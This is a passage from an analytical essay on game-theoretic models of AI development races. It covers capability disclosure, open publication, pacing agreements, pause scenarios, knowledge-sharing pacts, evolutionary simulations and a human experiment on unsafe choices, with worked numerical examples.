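When both racers have an adjusted enmity (*r*) of 0.75, secrecy is slightly safer, as one might expect in a fairly decisive race. If the racers differ, secrecy is also safer when the milder one leads, but revealing the gap is safer when the more hostile one leads. This is because a leader that discovers a wide gap can relax much more if the follower is mild than if it is desperate to win. Whether revealing capability makes a race safer therefore depends on who is behind as well as on how decisive the race is.

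Secrecy may not last even where it is safer. In all three rows, a follower that is 0.5 behind would gain by proving it, because the leader would then slow down, while a follower that is 0.1 behind would lose by proving it. If proof is possible, a follower that stays silent therefore reveals that it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure for future work. Their missile example is a reason for caution, because Khrushchev was far behind but boasted of being ahead. He also meant the boast to win foreign policy concessions, which the payoffs of a race model leave out.

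### Publishing capability research

Publishing research changes the racers' capabilities as well as what they know about those capabilities. Bostrom expects openness to make the final stages of a race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the state of the art.

A close race could prevent the leader from pausing. Bostrom imagines a leader that needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system is working. If several rivals are less than six months behind, doing that work may let a less careful team take the lead. The leader would also lose its lead if it adopted a safety measure that made its AI a hundred times slower. The larger the group near the front, the more likely it is to include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

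Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All labs then share one frontier and reach each milestone together, so speed no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab also bears the full danger of its own research. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its share of the added hazard. With a shared frontier, its research increases the common hazard and brings forward the common arrival date in the same proportion, so it weighs the two as the industry would.

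Under Gan's Proposition 3, labs in this situation choose the pace that would maximise their joint payoff. In Gan's main example, the three racing labs would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest but keeping separate frontiers would cut research to 0.33% and the risk to 12%.

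The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Labs in the model get no income from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose little by almost stopping research. Gan also lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

- They come with a lag, which gives the publishing lab a head start. At Gan's settings, six months would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6.
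- Labs keep some research private, which restores a private reason to speed up.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Gan and Bostrom disagree less than it seems, because they consider different amounts of sharing. In Bostrom's race, sharing narrows the gaps between labs, but there is still a prize for finishing first. Gan considers a race that no lab can win alone. Partial sharing could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness.

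The basic model shows what partial sharing does when one follower is reckless. The leader has a capability of 1.5. One follower has a capability of 1.3 and an *r* of 0.25, and another has a capability of 0.6 and an *r* of 1. The best performer always wins.

| What the leader does with its research | Limit set by the mild follower | Limit set by the reckless follower | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
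| Keeps it secret | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Shares it with the mild follower, which rises to 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Publishes it, so both followers rise to 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 90% |

The reckless follower was too far behind to affect the leader until publication brought it close. A leader can't choose which rivals benefit from a public paper, and those furthest behind may gain the most. A developer that reads everything and publishes nothing would do even better.

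Even with Gan's complete sharing, differences between labs matter. The proof requires only that total research settle at the right level, and doesn't fix each lab's contribution. Suppose one of the three labs believes that the hazard is a third of its true size. It will keep contributing after the others want to stop, and if they cut back, it can make up the difference. The least worried lab therefore determines the total. Total research rises from 0.06% to 0.33%, and the risk doubles from 6% to 12%. If the lab believes the hazard is an eleventh of its true size, the risk is 33%. Both risks are still far below the 75% for racing labs, so the main threat to Gan's result is probably unshared research. A lab that dreads a particular rival's victory has an especially strong reason to withhold its research.

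Real developers differ in this respect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) examines open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt. It finds large disparities in safety practice between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It recommends tiered release, in which developers release a model more openly if they have demonstrated that it is safe. Without a common standard, a capability becomes available to everyone as soon as the developer most willing to release it does so.

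A project may be able to ease the conflict by starting open and closing later. Bostrom points out that research published long before the dangerous stage will have spread anyway by the time it matters. Similarly, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American scientists began to conceal fission results around 1940, when a bomb started to look feasible.

A project that can stop publishing at any time has not committed to sharing. Bostrom sees a binding commitment to share as one of the main attractions of openness, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. In the basic model, the leader's safety is gap/*r*, where *r* is the follower's adjusted enmity, so publication that halves the gap leaves safety unchanged if it also halves *r*. That might happen between companies that mostly want profits, but it is less likely if the follower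 objects to what the leader plans to do with the technology.

### Showing unreleased models

A developer's internal model may be far more capable than the one it sells. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study how this affects pacing, or keeping to the speed of safety work. They add an extension in which the internal model earns profits and creates risk, but the rival sees it only after a fixed lag, *L*.

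A firm that secretly races builds a lead for the whole length of the lag before its rival can respond. If safety advances at a speed *g* and racing has a speed of 1, the lead is (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap. The firm therefore compares the profits from this lead with the danger of the race that follows. Their Proposition 4 distinguishes three levels of danger:

- If the hazard is low, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag.
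- If the hazard is intermediate, they can sustain it only up to some longest lag, L*.
- If the hazard is high, they can sustain it at any lag, because racing ahead of safety is not worth the danger.

Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short one makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

To get a feel for L*, suppose that safety advances half as fast as capability can. A year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and divides its rival's by 2.5, and firms discount the future at 20% a year. The hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. These numbers are only illustrative, but the longest lag is very sensitive to the hazard:

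| Hazard per year when ahead of safety | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 1.7 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 23 months |
| 50% or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms have the same view of the danger. If their views differ, each firm has its own longest lag, and pacing survives only if the actual lag is short enough for both. When one firm puts the hazard at 20% and the other at 6%, a lag of a year is short enough for the first but far too long for the second. Inspectors would do most good at the less worried firm. But if that firm puts the hazard below 5%, it would race even if inspection let its rival see everything.

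In the basic model, a more hostile racer, meaning one that loses more from its rival's success, cuts more corners. Here, that greater loss gives a firm more reason to avoid provoking a race. With a hazard of 10%, L* lengthens from 8 to 10 months if a rival's year of progress divides each firm's profits by 2.6 instead of 2.5. The added vulnerability helps only if the rival is currently pacing and will notice a breach.

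Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside them and report on their unreleased models. An evaluator could confirm how capable a model is without publishing how the firm built it, which would avoid much of the danger of sharing research.

Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can permanently stop development, but each suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and better monitoring reduces what it loses by waiting for that confirmation. When trust is at an intermediate level, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and only a further improvement restores it. When trust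 is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A partly transparent industry in which one firm is suspected of being the type that never stops could thus be worse off than a more secretive one.

### Revealing goals and safety practice

Bostrom is most favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals. Outsiders can find flaws in a developer's safety work, and they may be needed more there than in capability research, because a developer gets frequent, objective feedback on what its AI can do but much less on whether it is safe. It can therefore fool itself more easily about safety. This matters because a developer that overrates its own precautions behaves as if it were more hostile. Bostrom allows that outsiders could dilute the efforts of an exceptionally conscientious group, but notes that most groups will think this describes them.

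Bostrom says openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. But in the earlier calculations with safety skill, a leader that gave its follower a better safety method could make the race more dangerous. If a developer can let others inspect a technique without transferring it to a close rival, doing so is safer than transferring it.

The effect of revealing caution depends on who learns of it. A leader that learns its follower is more cautious than it feared can become much safer, as in the earlier example of unjustified suspicion. A follower responds less to learning that the leader is cautious, especially if the follower is not very cautious itself. In the earlier race with a gap of 0.2 and m = 10, learning that the leader's *r* is 0.5 rather than 1 raises the safety level of a follower with an *r* of 0.5 from 0.34 to 0.41, but raises that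 of a follower with an *r* of 1 only from 0.15 to 0.17.

A binding promise about safety practice can even lead a rival to overtake. Suppose the best performer always wins, the gap is 0.3, and the leader publicly commits to a safety level of 0.8 before the follower chooses. The follower can then win with any safety level below 0.5, and will do so if its *r* is above 0.375. If its *r* is 0.5, the promise lowers the winner's safety from 0.6 to 0.5. If its *r* is 1, the promise raises the winner's safety from 0.3 to 0.5, because the follower no longer has to drop every precaution to compete. The race becomes safer even though the more hostile racer wins. A leader with an *r* above 0.4 would not make this promise, and an outsider who disliked the follower's plans might not want it to.

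Bostrom argues that openness about goals should favour projects whose aims many people share, and should make rivals less willing to compromise safety to beat them. He suggests that developers back up statements of their goals by holding shares in one another's companies, doing joint research, or having a neutral third party monitor progress at several of them.

Openness about goals makes a race safer when rivals can accept those goals. In the earlier example with three labs, C led by 0.1, and A and B had an enmity of 0.9 toward it, of which 0.5 came from objections to its plans. If A and B did not know those plans, their enmity would be 0.4 and C could choose a safety level of 0.25. Once they find out, C has to cut its safety level to 0.11. Honesty about unpopular goals therefore makes this race more dangerous while C leads. It may still be worthwhile if investors, staff or governments respond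 by withdrawing their support before C is too far ahead to stop.

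## When can racers who differ still agree to slow down?

Racers who know everything about each other can still fail to slow down, for either of two reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it knew the other had stopped, although both would be better off if both stopped. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each would stop if it expected the other to stop, and races only because it doubts this. The careful and hasty developers in the opening example were in a prisoner's dilemma when they rated a disaster at −1 and in a trust game when they rated it at −3.

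Two racers in a trust game may need nothing more than a way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty, a reward or the threat of retaliation. (Worked numbers below are again new calculations from the published payoffs, unless a source is named.)

### Which game is an AI race?

Opponents of a slowdown usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because either side could gain a lot by breaking out of it. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes this argument and replies with a short calculation.

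In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A safe win is worth *W*, a safe loss costs the same amount, and a disaster costs *D*. Whoever builds first causes a disaster with probability *q*. A side that builds while the other holds back can therefore expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than nothing only if

q < W/(W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of disaster is below this crossover, and a trust game if it is above. The crossover is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad. Some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they could be in a trust game.

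The penalty for losing doesn't appear in the formula, because a side whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. The post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but this fear does raise how much trust is required. With W = 1, D = 9, q = 20% and a penalty of 1 for losing, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If the penalty is 3, that threshold rises to 62%.

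Suppose the two sides disagree about how bad a disaster would be. One puts *D* at 9 and the other at 2, so their crossovers are 10% and 33%. At a risk of 20%, the first side would stop if the second did, but the second gains 0.4 by building while the first holds back. The first side knows this, so it builds too. Their expected payoffs are then −1.8 and −0.4, although both would get 0 if neither built. Reassurance alone therefore can't secure an agreement if even one racer has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

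In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also model the race as a trust game, but for different reasons. They accept the main premise of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that such a powerful technology would tempt rivals to attack the project before it was finished, threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

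Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect.

Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build. The two examples differ mainly in how bad losing the race is compared with disaster, and racers may not agree about that.

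### When a state must either pause or race

Roussel and colleagues add a capability gap and some luck to this choice. They assume a 15% risk of disaster from racing, based on surveys. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction in those surveys was often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

They call the four possible situations Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. Which one applies depends on the gap and on how bad a disaster would be, which corresponds to caution, *d*. For two states with an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of m = 10, their formulas give these ranges of *d*:

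| Capability gap | Preemption: both race | Subversion: leader pauses, follower races | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.4 | Never | Below 4.1 | Never | Above 4.1 |

The trust game disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. Beyond that, any leader cautious enough for a joint pause to be possible would pause whatever the follower did, so only the follower needs persuading. At a gap of 0.2, the follower pauses only if *d* is at least 3.6. That threshold falls to 2.2 if enmity is 0.7 instead of 1, and to 1.6 if luck matters more (m = 5).

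Both states have the same *d* in the published model, but the appendix gives each its own threshold, so it is easy to see what happens if only one of them fears a disaster. With a gap of 0.2:

| Leader's d | Follower's d | Result | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both race | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | Leader pauses, follower races | 6% |
| 1 | 5 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 5 | 5 | Both pause | 0% |

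As before, a fearful leader makes the race much safer by pausing alone. A fearful follower makes a complete pause possible even if the leader is not especially worried, because a leader that is well ahead has little reason to take risks when nobody is chasing it. But that race is a trust game, in which each state will pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to pause too. The leader needs to think the follower is at least 14% likely to pause, while the follower needs to think the leader is at least 38% likely to. At this gap, equally cautious states never face a trust game.

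If the states are tied, having only one fearful state helps much less. A state with a *d* of 5 races against a state with a *d* of 1, because it would pause alone only if its *d* were above 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. But the polls surveyed Americans, and if the United States leads, rising American fear would move the race from the first row of the table to the second, where a complete pause would still depend on the follower.

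### Slowing to the speed of safety work

The states in that model choose only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks its word. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down enough for safety work to catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit could slow down like this without government intervention.

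As before, racing has a speed of 1, the safety threshold rises at a slower speed, *g*, and both firms face a shared hazard whenever the more capable one is above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end their profits. Until then, a firm's profits are

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. Two cutoffs determine what firms that start level with the threshold can do:

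| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

A firm that slows from racing to pacing gives up 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows too, the firm recovers (1 − *g*)β of that. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the rival will never slow down, pacing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

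In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, but it has the same effect on the value of racing as a constant hazard of 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, two firms that both start at the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing.

Even so, a leader that expects its rival to race forever won't slow down. Fudenberg and Koh start the leader on the threshold with the follower slightly behind. If the leader paces until the follower catches up and then has to race anyway, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. If it expects the follower to pace after catching up, it is willing to wait. Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice to pace therefore depends on whether it trusts the follower to pace too.

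In this version of the race, whenever both firms would gain from pacing together, they can sustain it by threatening to race forever after a breach, provided that they can see each other's progress. The race is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, identical firms prefer racing, though the public might not, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took social losses into account.

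Firms may also wait too long to slow down. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same other values, tied firms already above the threshold would stop to let safety catch up only if the wait were no longer than about the time racing would take to raise their profits by 13%. The most profitable agreement is also not always the safest. For some values between the cutoffs, firms that are patient enough can both earn more by taking turns developing ahead of safety than by pacing.

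### The less willing firm decides

Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 allows the two firms to have different profit functions. As long as the hazard is low enough for racing to be a credible threat, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to racing.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.6 and *g* is 0.5. The first firm has α = 2 and β = 1, so it would pace at any hazard above 0.5. The second has α = 2 and β = 0.4, so it would pace only above 0.8:

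| Firm | Hazard needed for pacing | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (β = 1) | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.385 |
| Second (β = 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.455 | 0.500 |

The second firm refuses to slow down, so both race. It loses less from its rival's progress than the first firm does, perhaps because it has loyal customers, so it also gains less when its rival slows down. It is no more reckless or greedy than the first firm, and it faces the same danger. In the basic model, a racer that minds losing less takes more precautions, but here that racer is the harder one to bring into an agreement.

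The first firm might offer to pay the second to slow down. At a hazard of 0.6 this would fail, because the second gains 0.045 from racing and the first loses only 0.015. At a hazard of 0.7 the second firm would still race if it were not paid, but it would gain only 0.022 by racing, while the first would lose 0.030. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, if the second firm could trust the first to keep paying.

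### A common rule and restraint by one lab

Gan is much more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, three identical labs each choose a share of computing power for capability research and keep that share throughout the takeoff period. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also leaves a lab exposed for longer to risk from the models it already has.

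A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would have the same effect as complete open source, stretching the period from 18 months to 69 and cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Under that rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.25%, just enough to offset receiving their profits a month later. Racing labs would need a reduction of 8.3% to accept the same delay. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard, and the other 7.5 arise because the labs are competing for the prize.

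If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%. Restraint by one lab achieves less:

| Share of computing power the restrained lab spends on research | Rivals' share | Risk if only one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the rivals slow down from 50% because they are now much more likely to win the prize and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one lab would instead make its rivals speed up.

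The improvement leaves the restrained lab worse off. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. A lab would therefore have to care about more than its own payoff to hold back alone.

Gan doesn't report what happens if two of the three labs hold back, but we can estimate it by interpolating between the published results. If two labs commit to the 0.06% share, the third would do best by cutting its own research to about 4%. The risk would then be about 17%, and even the two restrained labs would be better off than in the original race. If the third lab cared less about catastrophe and stayed at 50%, the risk would be 40%. The risk here doesn't depend only on the least willing lab, because each lab adds its own part of the hazard. But the two labs would need a binding commitment,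 since either could gain by speeding up again.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about voluntary restraint largely because of timing. In Gan's model, rivals can't punish a lab that breaks a pledge because they have already fixed their research shares. Gan acknowledges that labs able to respond to one another might behave differently.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says more bluntly that the companies are to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

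Under the accord Gan describes, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further checks. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Gan therefore expects it not to change the pace of the race. It could still make the race safer by increasing safety work, but some of the benefit would be lost. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

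This is a fair criticism of the accord as a way to slow development, but Gan's model leaves out that audits might reveal when a rival has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing more easily if they learn this quickly. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and even published audits would help only if the companies had first agreed on a pace.

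### Paying the follower in knowledge

A leader may be able to offer an unwilling follower knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) studies a pact in which the follower gives up its own research and the leader shares part of what it discovers.

In one model, two states build up basic AI knowledge, and each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. The states can make a pact under which only the leader does research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap constant, but it keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

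The leader is then certain to win, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because the follower only uses technology that the leader has already tested.

The gap between the leader and the follower must be large enough for the follower to give up its chance of winning. If basic AI knowledge is not very valuable, any gap above that size will do, and a follower that is far enough behind may drop out even without a pact. If basic knowledge is more valuable, the follower keeps doing research however far behind it is. A leader with a very large lead may then prefer racing to sharing, so the gap must also be small enough for the follower to remain a threat.

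In one example, winning brings 1 per period and the penalty for losing is 4. Both racers prefer the pact to racing only when the gap between them is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the follower prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader does. If the penalty for losing is only 1, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make this kind of agreement possible.

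Both states have the same stakes in the draft. But in these examples each would race forever without a pact, so a state's decision depends only on its own stakes, and the results can be combined:

| Leader's cost of losing | Follower's cost of losing | Gaps at which the pact works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 4 | None |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Racers are most likely to agree to slow down when the leader greatly fears losing and the follower does not. A leader with little fear of losing sees no reason to offer its rival concessions, even if the rival would accept them.

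Sharing knowledge with the follower can sustain an agreement to slow down when paying it cash would fail. If the leader pays the follower not to do research, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before then, so the leader has no reason to start paying. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the follower able to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

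Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The first American and Soviet drafts simply banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 text promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

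The treaty only partly supports the model. Security guarantees from allies also persuaded countries not to build weapons, and at least one historian denies that the treaty was a bargain over technology. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. An AI pact would carry a similar danger, because the knowledge that deters the leader from breaking the pact would also help the follower if it decided to race again.

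## What do simulated populations and experiments show?

The models so far assume that racers work out their best choice. Real developers may simply copy whatever has paid off for others, and evolutionary race models describe where that leads. They simulate a population of developers that race one another and sometimes copy those who have done better. Experiments replace the simulated developers with people or language models. (Worked numbers below are new calculations from the published payoffs and estimates, unless a source is named.)

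### Developers that copy what pays

In the game designed by Han and colleagues, two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round, a safe developer moves one step and pays a safety cost of 1, while an unsafe one moves *s* steps and pays nothing. They also split a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is split equally if they tie.

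Others may find out that a developer was unsafe in a round, in which case it loses that round's benefit. A setback may also destroy everything the developer has earned. The probability of a setback grows with the developer's share of unsafe rounds and reaches *p* if it is always unsafe.

Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which means safe at first and then copying its rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff per round with another's and adopts the other's rule with probability

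1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

With β = 0.1, it copies a developer that earns 10 more 73% of the time.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If the prize is worth 1 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

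A safe developer always loses to an unsafe one here, so selection is much stronger than in the earlier calculations, where racers adjusted their safety levels in response to each other.

A group of safe developers earns more than a group of unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only if safe developers also earn more than unsafe ones in an even mix of the two, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the cutoffs for p are 33% and 78%. Between these cutoffs, developers would earn more if all were safe, but copying success makes them unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. With five developers in each race instead of two, the zone runs from 33% to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat any number of safe ones.

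Han and colleagues argue that when the level of risk is below 33%, developers gain from taking risks and regulation would do harm. This conclusion depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes a prize worth 1.5 times as much to developers who reach it 1.5 times as fast. If developers cared only about their total winnings, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 67%.

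In a long race, the prize is so distant that only the benefits along the way matter. Without monitoring, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones when *p* is below 50%, because they avoid the cost of safety. But imitation favours conditional developers over unsafe ones once *p* is above 25%. When *p* is between 25% and 50%, developers can therefore end up safer than is most profitable, and Han and colleagues suggest that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

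That advice doesn't apply to disasters that harm the public, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. In a supplement, they let a setback affect the safe rival too. Short races hardly change, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. Long races become slightly less safe, because caution no longer protects a developer from its rival's setback.

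### When some developers have more rivals than others

Any two developers in that model are equally likely to meet. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places developers in networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbours. The developers differ in how many neighbours they have, but not in their values, speeds or safety costs.

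On a grid where everybody has four neighbours, developers behave unsafely about as often as in a population where everyone meets everyone. In networks where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have many, unsafe behaviour is less common across most of the short races that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated, especially when a developer's neighbours also tend to race each other. The dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear, and the uneven network makes little difference at its low-risk end.

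Hubs tend to be safer than other developers in the dilemma zone, likely because being copied changes what they earn. When neighbours copy a successful unsafe hub, the hub faces unsafe rivals in many races and earns less. A safe hub earns more when its neighbours copy it, and it attracts further imitators.

The effect depends on hubs earning more in total because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were roughly the same as on the grid. Safety therefore improves because a few developers are much more successful and more widely copied than the rest, which may or may not be true of AI companies.

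Cimpeanu and colleagues also added developers that always act safely, which is the closest their study comes to a difference in values. Placing these developers at the hubs made the rest of the population act much more safely in the dilemma zone. In a long race, one such developer at the largest hub in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make everyone act safely, even where taking risks would have produced a higher payoff. Similar developers had very little effect in a population without hubs.

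This need not contradict the basic race model, in which a cautious leader has little influence and the follower's values matter most, because the two models describe different kinds of influence. A hub influences others because they imitate it, while a follower influences the leader by threatening to overtake. A safety-minded company that others admire could have the first kind of influence without the second.

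### What people did in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, describes a similar game played by people. The experimenters recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw the other's choice. They earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

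The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

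The table shows what players could expect if they made the same choice in every round, and how often participants were actually unsafe after the first round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the other player does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is a trust game, and players do far better when both are safe than when both are unsafe. Yet participants made more unsafe choices than safe ones.

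One reason may be that, as in the basic model, a tiny cut in safety could decide the race. A player who was unsafe just once against a rival who was always safe would win a nine-round race by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that player's chance of a setback would be only 10%.

Before collecting data, the experimenters planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups. They found no difference, with an effect size (the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread among participants) of −0.03. They then added the 10% group, which was unsafe more often than the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. These effects are small to moderate, and the risk may not fully explain them, because the experimenters ran the groups at different times and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Neither difference is statistically significant once the analysis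 adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what participants did. If both had just acted safely and the rival then switched to acting unsafely, a participant with a 50% chance of acting unsafely would become about 65% likely to do so. The size of this response is uncertain because some pairs were more reckless than others, which makes players look as though they were reacting to each other. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the estimated response was less than half as strong and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

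The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. The paper's estimates imply that the effect of being ahead depended on what had happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8% |
| Only the participant unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

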